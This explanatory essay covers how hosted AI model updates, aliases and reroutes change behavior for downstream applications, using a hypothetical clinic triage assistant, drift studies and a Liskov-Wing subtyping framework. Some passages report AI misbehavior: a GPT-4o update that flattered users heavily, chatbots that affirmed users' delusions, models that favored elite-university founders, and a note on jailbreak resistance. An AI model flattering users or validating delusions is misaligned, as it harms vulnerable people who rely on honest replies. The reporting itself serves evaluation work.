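# Model version updates and behavioral substitutability for downstream systems

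## Hosted models, their versions and the applications built on them

A hosted model is an AI model that a company runs on its own computers and sells access to over the internet. Customers don't get a copy of the model. Their software sends it text and receives text back, and they pay by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their language models this way, and businesses have built products on them, from coding tools to systems that sort incoming mail.

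The provider is the company that hosts the model, and the integrator is whoever builds an application on it. A downstream system is the integrator's whole application, including the prompts, the code around the model, any output filters, and the people who act on the output.

Providers replace their models often. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, sixty days later. A new version is usually better on average, but it can still break an application that an integrator tuned to the old one. Integrators would like providers to promise that updates will preserve the behavior that keeps their users safe. It is hard to say whether a provider could truthfully promise this, partly because "the model changed" can mean several different things.

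A hypothetical clinic illustrates the difference between a hosted model and an application built on it. Patients write to the clinic through a web portal, and a triage assistant built on a hosted model reads each message before a nurse does. The assistant drafts a reply and returns JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a field named "urgent" that is either true or false. If the field is true, the clinic's code pages the nurse on call. If it is false, the patient gets the drafted reply and the message waits in the ordinary queue. The clinic has three requirements: the assistant must escalate emergencies, it must not change drug doses, and it must always return the "urgent" field in the form the code expects. The model may correctly recognize that a patient reporting chest tightness needs urgent care, but the code won't page a nurse if the field is missing.

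### What a call contains

Each call names a model and includes the integrator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and some settings. On Anthropic's service, the effort setting controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers, on five levels from low to max. Another setting, `max_tokens`, caps the length of the output, including reasoning. The integrator can also declare tools, which are functions for the integrator's code to run when the model requests them and supplies the arguments. The response contains a list of blocks (reasoning, text, tool requests), a stop reason, and the name of the model that produced it.

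The clinic gets its JSON by declaring a tool whose arguments include "urgent", forcing the model to call it on every message, and reading the arguments. Many integrators did the same on Claude Opus 5, judging by Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026), a working list of what breaks in the move to the next version.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A snapshot is a model version with a fixed name. The name often includes a date, as in `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, which first appeared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic has since dropped the dates, but `claude-opus-5` is still a fixed name, according to the *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5.

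An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises using the alias only in projects that intentionally prefer family names. `claude-opus-5` looks similar but pins a version, so an integrator has to read the documentation to learn whether a name is pinned.

Pinning a version also works only until the provider retires it. A provider deprecates a version when it announces the version's withdrawal, and retires it when it stops serving it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026. Since then, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), all requests to that model on Anthropic's API return an error.

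### How the model behind a name changes

The simplest way for a provider to change the model an application uses is to move an alias. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accepts the short name `opus`, which now means Opus 5.5. Digital Matters notes that developers who run the tool on its defaults have been on the new model since September 22 without choosing it. On Microsoft Foundry, one of the cloud platforms that resell Claude, `opus` does not mean Opus 5.5, so the same name can mean different models on different platforms.

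Google went further with Gemini 2.5. On September 22, its documentation still described the 2.5 models as not deprecated and available to existing users, according to TechDevNotes' change log. On November 2, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and gave integrators 29 days' notice that it would send their requests to Gemini 3 models. On December 1, it began sending 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2.5 Flash requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the new models' prices, according to Google's changelog entry for that day, carried in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite remains in service.

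Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a redirect is worse than Anthropic's approach, where the old name stops working, because a shutdown produces errors on day one while a redirect keeps returning successful answers from a different model. Mobile apps are the most exposed, since a copy on a phone keeps its old model name until the owner updates it. For the clinic, Firerun is surely right. The clinic's code can send the message to a nurse when a call fails, but it has no reason to do anything differently when a call succeeds with another model. This assumes that someone wrote code to catch the error. For a recipe app that its developer abandoned a year ago, the redirect is better because the app keeps working.

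Google plans another redirect for December 15, from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models share a request format and rate limits, "so existing integrations keep working", according to the changelog. But in the same entry, Google warns that Carbon can spend more tokens on reasoning and tells developers to check their output caps and timeouts. An assistant with a ten-second timeout might therefore stop working.

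The model that answers can also differ from one request to the next. Providers run classifiers, automatic filters that screen requests for dangerous uses, and may send flagged requests to another model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, describes safeguards on Fable 5 that sent some requests to a weaker model. i-SCOOP reports that flagged Claude Opus 5 requests fall back to Opus 4.8 by default in Anthropic's own apps, and that API customers can turn on the same fallback. Opus 5.5 can also fall back, to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The response names the model that answered, so *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) is a little strong in calling this silent, though integrators will notice the switch only if their code checks the name.

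The fallback model can also change. Anthropic offers a "default" setting that picks whichever model it currently recommends for the category of refusal. When Opus 5 came out, biology requests that Fable 5's filters blocked began going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. An integrator on the default setting can therefore get a new fallback model without changing its own configuration. This could matter to the clinic, because a patient's question about an infection or a poison might trip a biology filter.

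Even when a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) stay the same, changes to the software around it can change its output. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn. According to the company's explanation, quoted in a forum thread started by mfiguiere, this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive" and affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until April 10. Users who had pinned the exact model were affected too.

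### Errors and quiet changes

Integrators face interface changes, which make previously working requests fail with an error, and behavior changes, which alter the answers to requests that still succeed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the two under separate headings. Google's redirect caused both at once. Some requests with old settings, such as a fixed reasoning budget, began to fail, while plain requests succeeded but were answered by a different model.

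Claude Opus 5.5 is a good case because Anthropic documented both kinds. Digital Matters goes through its list, which has four requests that worked on Opus 5 and now return error 400, the code for a request that the server rejects as invalid:

- turning the model's reasoning off;
- forcing the model to call a tool;
- declaring an older version of the tool that lets the model operate a computer, on Anthropic's own API or Google Cloud;
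- sending the model's earlier reasoning back after editing the conversation that came before it, for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

Because of the account date in the last item, two integrators can send the same request to the same model on the same day, and only one of them gets an error.

Four other changes raise no error. Text that the model writes between tool calls now arrives inside reasoning blocks that are empty by default, so an interface that showed this text to users stops displaying it. The model reasons more on each turn. Anthropic has added new categories of refusal. The default effort has dropped from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's table of models.

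Suppose the clinic changes the model name and nothing else. Its first message fails because it forces a tool call. Everyone notices the error, and a developer can fix it the same afternoon. Digital Matters gives two remedies. The clinic can use structured outputs, which constrain the response to a fixed format, or it can make the tool call optional, tell the model clearly to make it, and turn on strict checking of the arguments. With an optional call, however, the model can answer in ordinary text. If the clinic doesn't plan for this, its assistant may pass a morning's testing and then occasionally return a reply with no "urgent" field. The fix for an interface change would then have introduced a behavior change, which is worse than the original error because it is harder to notice.

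The clinic also never set an effort level, so its messages now get medium effort instead of high. This may not make the responses worse. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort caught 72% of the known bugs in its code review tests, while Opus 5 at high effort caught 56%. But code review results are weak evidence of how well the model handles messages about chest pain. In its Fable 5.2 guide, Anthropic warns about the opposite case, in which switching models raises the default effort, and notes that the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

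Some changes fall between the two headings. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, with two breaking changes. One is that requests with no reasoning setting, which ran without reasoning on Opus 4.8, run with it on Opus 5. The server still accepts these requests, but the response may now begin with a reasoning block, which breaks code that treats the first block as the answer. Length caps cause similar trouble. On Fable 5.1, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the model from reasoning, so a small cap on output was usually enough. At medium effort and above, Fable 5.2 reasons despite that line, and the reasoning can use up the whole cap before the answer begins. In both cases the server reports success, but the clinic gets no usable result for the patient's message.

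### Which behaviors are relevant to safety

Most differences between versions, such as a warmer tone or more headings, have nothing to do with safety. About five behaviors in downstream systems protect users from harm. The model refuses what it should refuse, such as a patient's request that a clinic's assistant double a dose. It escalates to a person when a case is beyond it. It asks before doing something that can't be undone, which would matter if the clinic ever let its assistant cancel prescriptions. It admits uncertainty, for example by telling a patient when it can't judge a rash from a description. It also outputs the signal that a filter or a piece of code reads, which for the clinic is the "urgent" field.

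Providers test for some behavioral changes between versions, and they do find them. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the new model is much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or to act outside the boundaries it has been given. The system card for Opus 5, the document on capabilities and safety testing released with the model, describes a subtler change. Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 across Anthropic's usage-policy, wellbeing, child-safety and bias tests, with a low rate of refusing harmless requests. But in some harm-reduction contexts, such as conversations meant to make a risky habit less dangerous, its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than is desirable. The added detail is more than a matter of style when the subject is, say, how much of a drug a person can take.

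The signal is the easiest of the five to overlook because it looks like formatting to the provider. Anthropic or Google can test whether a new model still declines to help with a poisoning, but only the integrator knows that a nurse's pager at one clinic depends on a field named "urgent". Unless the integrator tells the provider, pre-release safety tests are unlikely to cover that dependency.

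## What has been measured when versions change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which later studies of version changes often cite, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave all four snapshots the same eight tasks: two sets of math problems, sensitive questions, an opinion survey, questions that required searching Wikipedia, short programming problems, medical licensing exam questions and visual puzzles. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.1. A model's answers vary little at that setting, so large differences between March and June are unlikely to be due to chance.

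In the best-known task, the models had to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]", because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning, although the prompt still asked for it. Half the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so its accuracy was close to chance.

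| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78.0% | 31.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Code that passes tests exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
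| Code that passes after removing extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Some of these changes improved safety. The June GPT-4 directly answered far fewer of the 100 questions that a model isn't supposed to answer, and it was more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But its refusals went from a paragraph of reasons in March to a one-line apology in June. A patient who asks the clinic's assistant to double a dose and gets only an apology isn't told why doubling it would be dangerous.

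The programming result matters most to integrators. The June GPT-4 wrapped its code in triple quote marks, which chat windows use to format code, and the website that checked the answers couldn't run them, so only 10% passed. Once Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, against 52% for March. An application that ran the June answers directly would have failed nine times out of ten, even though the code itself was better.

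Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these changes share a cause, which is that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with instructions not tied to any particular task, one of which asked for a yes or no inside square brackets. The March GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, because it put the answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter. A program that looks for the exact string "[yes]" would reject nearly every June answer, though a person would hardly notice the capital letter. The June version also did worse at following two formatting instructions at once, even though it followed each one alone about as well as before.

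The study also measured self-disagreement, which is how often one unchanged version gives different answers to the same input. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Those two figures are needed to estimate how much of the 27% came from the update and how much was noise.

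### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not show that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, although many readers took it as proof of this within days of its release. A model's capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months and which providers never repeat for a finished model. Its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper form of further training that providers redo regularly. An update can therefore change how a model responds to a given prompt without changing what it can do.

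Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. In the first version of the study all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. In their view all four models were equally bad at the task, and some scored higher only because they tended to guess "prime".

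Chen and colleagues revised the study by adding 500 composites, scoring the code again with the extra text removed, and writing the instruction-following tests. GPT-4's accuracy on the prime task still dropped, in apparent conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor, who used very different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, so the added composites were mostly numbers like 16450, which the March GPT-4 correctly called composite because it ends in 0. Most likely, the March version could recognize easy composites and called all other numbers prime, while the June version did not check for easy composites.

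When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed every prime up to 139, said that none of them divides 19997, and correctly concluded that it is prime. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model never did the divisions. Another transcript in the revised study supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, because in it the March version wrote that 3 does not divide 4323, when 3 × 1441 = 4323.

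Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of this demonstrates a lost capability. Chen's co-author James Zou didn't claim one either. He told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

An integrator is affected either way, because the application keeps sending the same prompt and has to work with whatever comes back. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is little comfort to a user that an ability still exists if bringing it out now takes a new prompt. They describe the prompts needed as only slightly different in slides from an October 2023 talk (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). A developer who knows that something has changed can easily make that fix, but the clinic would keep running the old prompt until somebody noticed that the pager had been quiet.

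### One update, different effects on different prompts

Chen and colleagues mostly used one prompt per task. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, also varied the prompt. Their task, like the clinic's triage, sorts text into two classes. They had five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used two datasets, 1,000 comments from the public commenting platform Civil Comments and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. The four prompts were a simple instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed instruction that explained what counts as toxic, and the simple instruction with two examples.

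One study treated every pair of models as a possible update from the older to the newer, which gave ten updates. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than five points.

The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. When OpenAI moved the `gpt-3.5-turbo` alias from its March 2023 snapshot to the June one, accuracy on the Civil Comments set fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simple instruction and rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two examples. The detailed instruction was the best prompt on that set for four models in a row, but on the fifth, `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, it scored 73.3% and the prompt with examples scored 82.0%. A developer who had chosen a prompt by comparing them on an earlier model would have used the wrong one on this model. The effect could also depend on the text. The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003`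 lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by 16.8% on average and raised it on the Civil Comments set by 11.8%.

Ma and colleagues also looked at which individual answers changed. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in an update, a change that later research calls a negative flip. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose, the new version still got at least one item wrong that the old one had got right. An integrator who compares only average accuracy will miss these flips.

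The new errors on the GitHub set were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of those errors. A moderation filter built on these models would have started to let abuse through while its overall score looked acceptable. Severe abuse was overrepresented among the misses, though the set had only 74 toxic discussions, so the breakdown by type of abuse is rough. For the clinic, the equivalent would be an update that sorts routine messages better but misses more emergencies.

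Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. Only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments were toxic, so a filter that approved every comment would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the 20 pairings of model and prompt. Emergencies are probably rare among a clinic's messages too, so a triage assistant that never paged a nurse could still have high accuracy.

Ma and colleagues found that version changes affect more than borderline cases. They ran each input 20 times with more randomness to see how stable a model's answer was. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the answer was the same all 20 times. A developer therefore can't find the vulnerable inputs just by looking for those where the old version gave varying answers.

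### Changes behind an unchanged name

Both studies compared models with different names. An integrator who keeps using the same name wants to know whether the model's behavior stays the same.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users who are slipping into delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with conspiratorial or manic ideas over 20 turns. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviors, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with those from mid-August on the same 14 opening messages, using GPT-5 as the grader for both. In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful, and by October the ratio had reversed.

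Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which Kirgis and colleagues tested in the same way, behaved about the same in both months, which makes a fault in the test setup less likely. The change was also clearly an improvement. The GPT-5 name they tested is an alias. OpenAI's documentation, which they quote in an appendix, describes it as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the alias behaved as documented. Their result is therefore better evidence against building on an alias than against testing. They go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" because what users get the next day can differ dramatically even when the version remains the same.

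A change under a dated name would be more troubling, since integrators pin dated names precisely to prevent this. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports one for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. In Liu's setup, one model answers questions using one of eleven prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step". GPT-4o judges each answer against a baseline answer, and a program shifts weight toward the strategies that win. Liu then asks whether weights learned on text tasks distort those learned afterwards on visual tasks. The measure is

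γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖,

where each w is the list of eleven weights at the end of training. A γ of zero means that the earlier text training left no trace. Over eight runs in May 2026 the average was 1.176, with individual runs between 0.738 and 1.741. Over eight runs in June it was exactly 0.000 every time.

Liu's results are poor evidence that OpenAI changed a pinned snapshot, though Liu calls a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation. Liu's requests went through a proxy service called api2d, so the change could have happened there. A different judge would also normally produce a smaller number, not exactly zero in all eight runs. Exact zeros are what a broken pipeline would give if the weights never moved. When Liu reran the experiment on June 27 through another service, DMXAPI, the strong effect returned, with averages of 1.254 and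 1.007 in two sets of five runs. Liu describes one of these later tests as a replication on the official API, but states elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted one. The case does show that a measurement made through a hosted model can stop reproducing within a month.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) has much better data on the same question. Facchini had models act as a venture investor and decide whether to fund a startup and with how much money. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on September 14, 2025, again exactly a year later, and a third time five weeks after that, with 5,400 calls per run. The prompts matched byte for byte across the year.

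The model favored founders from elite universities in all three runs. The gap, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the amounts), was 0.47 in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. The pattern across all nine effects that Facchini measured changed over the year (p = 0.005 in a joint test), but two runs five weeks apart closely matched.

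Facchini sets out several limits to the result. No single effect changed significantly once the analysis corrected for testing nine effects and treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. The software didn't record which model answered in 2025, so the identification of that model rests on the code Facchini used. Facchini also wrote the hypotheses about change after collecting the data for both years. And the outputs can't show whether the provider swapped the model or served the same weights differently. The study gives good support for the claim that the answers behind this model name shifted somewhat over a year, but not for the claim that OpenAI broke its snapshot.

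The same study shows how easily noise can be mistaken for an update. Within a single run in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Five weeks later, its whole-run preference had halved from 0.34 to 0.17, which Facchini attributes to instability in the model. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, and that change held up after the corrections. In the October run, the first five rounds of calls took 48 minutes and the next twenty took 18 minutes. The way Anthropic served the model may have changed partway through, although the difference in speed alone doesn't prove it.

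Small tests can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed a test for safe handling of text. The paper attributes this to a silent infrastructure change, but ordinary variation could also explain one failure on one prompt.

### What carries over to a successor

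Facchini also compared retired or older models with their replacements. Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. Google and Mistral had retired their models within the year, and the DeepSeek model was no longer available through the service Facchini used. Each successor differed from its predecessor in the overall pattern of its biases, but the preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs, across models from five companies. An integrator who replaced any of these models would still have had this bias, but the earlier measurement of it would no longer have been accurate.

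DeepSeek is the most striking example. Its old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. The new model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds. Facchini could test the old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI. For DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, the comparison spans a year, so some of the difference may come from the passage of time and not from the change of model.

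Moral judgments also shift between versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. The same paper criticizes Naser, Chen and colleagues, and Kirgis and colleagues for not stating how small a change their methods could detect. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at every major provider, larger and more capable models judged moral dilemmas less like the human baseline. It used a small sample of questions and answers and describes its results as preliminary. If the pattern is real, integrators who always take the newest model are drifting steadily in one direction, and they wouldn't see this by comparing each version only with the one before.

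### Failures in working systems

The best-described production failure involves a system that turned plain-English requests into reports. A team built it on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and moved to 3.7 and 4.0 without incident, according to The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production*. That article summarizes an account that The Alert Desk's *AI Upgrades Gone Wrong* credits to VentureBeat. For each request, the model returned JSON with a description, the API call to make, and a `post_body` field for filters such as dates and region. By mid-2025 the system was producing several hundred reports a month.

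Then the team rolled out Sonnet 4.5. For a meaningful share of requests, the new model put the contents of `post_body` into the description and left the field empty. The rest of the system read the empty field and ran the call without filters. Depending on the database, the user got an error or, worse, a report that covered every region or all of history. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes asked a clarifying question, which is sensible for an assistant, but the team had written no code to handle one.

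Rolling back was complicated, even though Sonnet 4.0 was still available. Between deploying 4.0 and deploying 4.5, the team had added integrations and qualified them against 4.5, so going back meant testing each one again on 4.0 under time pressure. Pinning therefore gives an integrator a safe version to return to only for the parts of an application that have been tested on that version.

In the retelling, the team blames its own prompt, which described what each field was for but didn't state that the description had to be ordinary language with no other fields inside it. Earlier versions had followed that rule anyway. The account is anonymous and gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how bad the problem was. It does describe an integrator that relied on behavior nobody had promised and discovered this only after the behavior changed.

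*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports a similar failure in Pi, a coding tool that lets a model edit files by sending the file's path and a list of replacements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields to the items in that list. The edit is usually right, but Pi checks the format strictly, so it rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Ronacher did not find this in either model's predecessors, so the newest models were worse than the older ones on this tool. Anyone who turned on strict checking, as the clinic might after its move to Opus 5.5, would at least see this failure. Looser code might ignore the extra fields, which is harmless here.

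A newer version can also cost more than its price suggests. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) tested whether newer and cheaper means better by running 150 agent tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which is 33% cheaper per token. It reports that the answer was more complicated.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users so heavily that many complained they couldn't use it. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, as Kirgis and colleagues recount. They include agreeing too readily among the harms in their test, because a user in a manic episode needs a reply that doesn't praise every idea.

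Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, attributed a month of complaints about the company's coding tool to three causes: the idle-session bug, a March 4 reduction in the tool's default effort from high to medium, and a line added to the system prompt on April 16 that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The model did not change, and Anthropic's API was unaffected, but integrators who had built on the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, did get the worse behavior.

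All three changes got past Anthropic's checks, in different ways:

- The company knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly less capable, and judged the loss worth the speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- The idle-session bug passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.
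- The word limit went through several weeks of testing without a regression. Only after the complaints did Anthropic run a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The third case is the most relevant to whether a provider can promise that an update preserves behavior. Anthropic looked for harm and sincerely believed there was none, but its tests didn't cover the right thing. At first it also couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, because the three changes affected different users at different times. If a provider with full access to its own system takes weeks to confirm a change, an integrator who sees only the answers will usually do worse.

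### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often an update breaks a downstream system, because people write up the failures that surprise them and have little reason to report upgrades that go smoothly. The team in the Sonnet 4.5 story upgraded twice without incident, and those upgrades appear in print only because the third went wrong.

A few published results did show stability. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common benchmarks. Facchini cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 known biases in managerial decisions. Facchini also ran five models twice in the fall of 2026, each under an unchanged name, and three showed no significant change after correction. In *Test Before You Deploy*, database and login functions stayed stable across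 Claude versions, while tasks with structured JSON output varied more. The JSON result fits the production cases, where format broke more often than content, but the paper relies on a small manual check.

Selection also hides some failures, because the ones that reach a blog post are mostly ones that somebody could see, such as a rejected tool call or an absurd report. If an update made the clinic's assistant slightly less likely to flag a stroke, the clinic might never connect a bad outcome to the update, and no one would write about it. Retirement hides some changes too, since Facchini couldn't retest three of the four models from 2025 after they were retired.

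Even the studies with a proper denominator don't give a general rate. The 58.8% that Ma and colleagues report covers one model family and one task, and some of their ten updates skip versions that an integrator would probably have used. Facchini found a difference in all four successors, but with 5,400 calls per model, tests can detect differences too small to affect any application. The number of updates found to "change behavior" depends on how sensitive the tests are and how large a difference the researcher counts as a change.

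To measure how often updates cause failures, a study would have to choose a set of applications in advance, define failure for each, and run all of them through every update, including the updates nobody complains about. None of these studies did that, and none measured how often a whole downstream system, including its filters and people, stops protecting its users after an update.

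## The substitution principle in software

The team whose reporting system broke on Sonnet 4.5 had relied on behavior that nobody had promised. Programmers had this problem long before hosted models existed. Different people write the parts of a large program and replace them at different times, and nobody can recheck the whole program after every replacement. Programmers therefore need a rule for when a new part can replace an old one, and the best-known rule comes from the computer scientists Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing.

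Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, start from the types in object-oriented programming languages. A type is a kind of object, such as a list or a bank account, along with the methods (operations) that programs can call on it. If S is a subtype of T, a programmer may use an object of type S wherever the code expects a T. Compilers check part of this by confirming that S has T's methods and that the arguments and results fit. But a stack and a queue might both have a `put` method that adds an item and a `get` method that removes one, so a compiler could accept either in place of the other. A stack returns its newest item and a queue returns its oldest, so a program written for one will probably go wrong with the other. Similarly, a new model may fill the clinic's "urgent" field with true or false on every message, as the code expects, and still be wrong about which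 patients need a nurse.

### The subtype requirement

Liskov and Wing therefore require subtypes to preserve behavior. If S is a subtype of T, any property that can be proved from T's specification to hold for every object of type T must also hold for every object of type S.

The requirement covers only what follows from the specification, which is the stated list of properties that users may rely on. A subtype may drop any other property, even one that happens to hold for every existing T.

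In a specification of this kind, each method has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the method then guarantees. The type as a whole has an invariant, which holds in every state the object can be in, and a history constraint, which relates any earlier state of the object to any later one. S is a subtype of T if it meets these rules:

- S's version of a method accepts every call that T's version accepted, and possibly more (pre_T ⇒ pre_S).
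- S's version guarantees everything that T's version guaranteed, and possibly more (post_S ⇒ post_T).
- S's version signals no exception that T's version could not signal, because a caller who expects a T has no code for an unknown one.
- S's invariant implies T's invariant.
- S's history constraint implies T's history constraint.

The old precondition implies the new one, while the other implications run from new to old. A caller that meets the old specification's requirements therefore also meets the new one's, and gets at least what the old specification guaranteed.

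Liskov and Wing deal only with safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, and leave out liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For the clinic, "no draft ever changes a dose" is a safety property and "every patient eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. A replacement that obeys all the rules could therefore still never reply to a patient.

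### A bag and a stack

Liskov and Wing's main example is a bag, a container that holds up to a fixed number of integers in no particular order. They show that a stack, which also has a fixed limit but keeps its items in order, is a subtype of the bag.

| Method | What must hold before the call | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bag: `put(i)` | The bag holds fewer items than its bound | The bag also contains i |
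| Stack: `push(i)` | The stack holds fewer items than its limit | i is the last item in the sequence |
| Bag: `get()` | The bag is not empty | The caller has received some item, and the bag has lost it |
| Stack: `pop()` | The stack is not empty | The caller has received the last item, and the stack has lost it |

To compare a stack with a bag, Liskov and Wing use an abstraction function that maps each stack to a bag. The function keeps the items and the limit but drops the order of the items, so a stack with the items 3, 5, 3 and a limit of 10 becomes a bag with two 3s, one 5 and a bound of 10.

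The proof for `push` starts from a state in which the bag's rules permit a `put`, so the bag holds fewer items than its limit. The abstraction function preserves the number of items and the limit, so the stack is also below its limit and `push` accepts the call. The call adds i to the end of the stack's sequence, and ignoring the order gives the original bag with i added.

A similar argument explains why a stack can be a subtype of a bag, even though a stack always removes the last item and a bag may remove any. The bag's specification leaves open which item `get` returns, so code that uses a bag has to work whichever item comes back, including the last one. A bag can't replace a stack, because a program that uses a stack may need the last item, and the bag's specification doesn't guarantee that `get` returns it. A queue is also a subtype of the bag, since a bag may return the oldest item.

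The bag can have such different successors only because its specification is loose. *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (Liskov and Wing, 1999), a revised version of the paper, advises designers of type families to decide carefully in advance what may vary.

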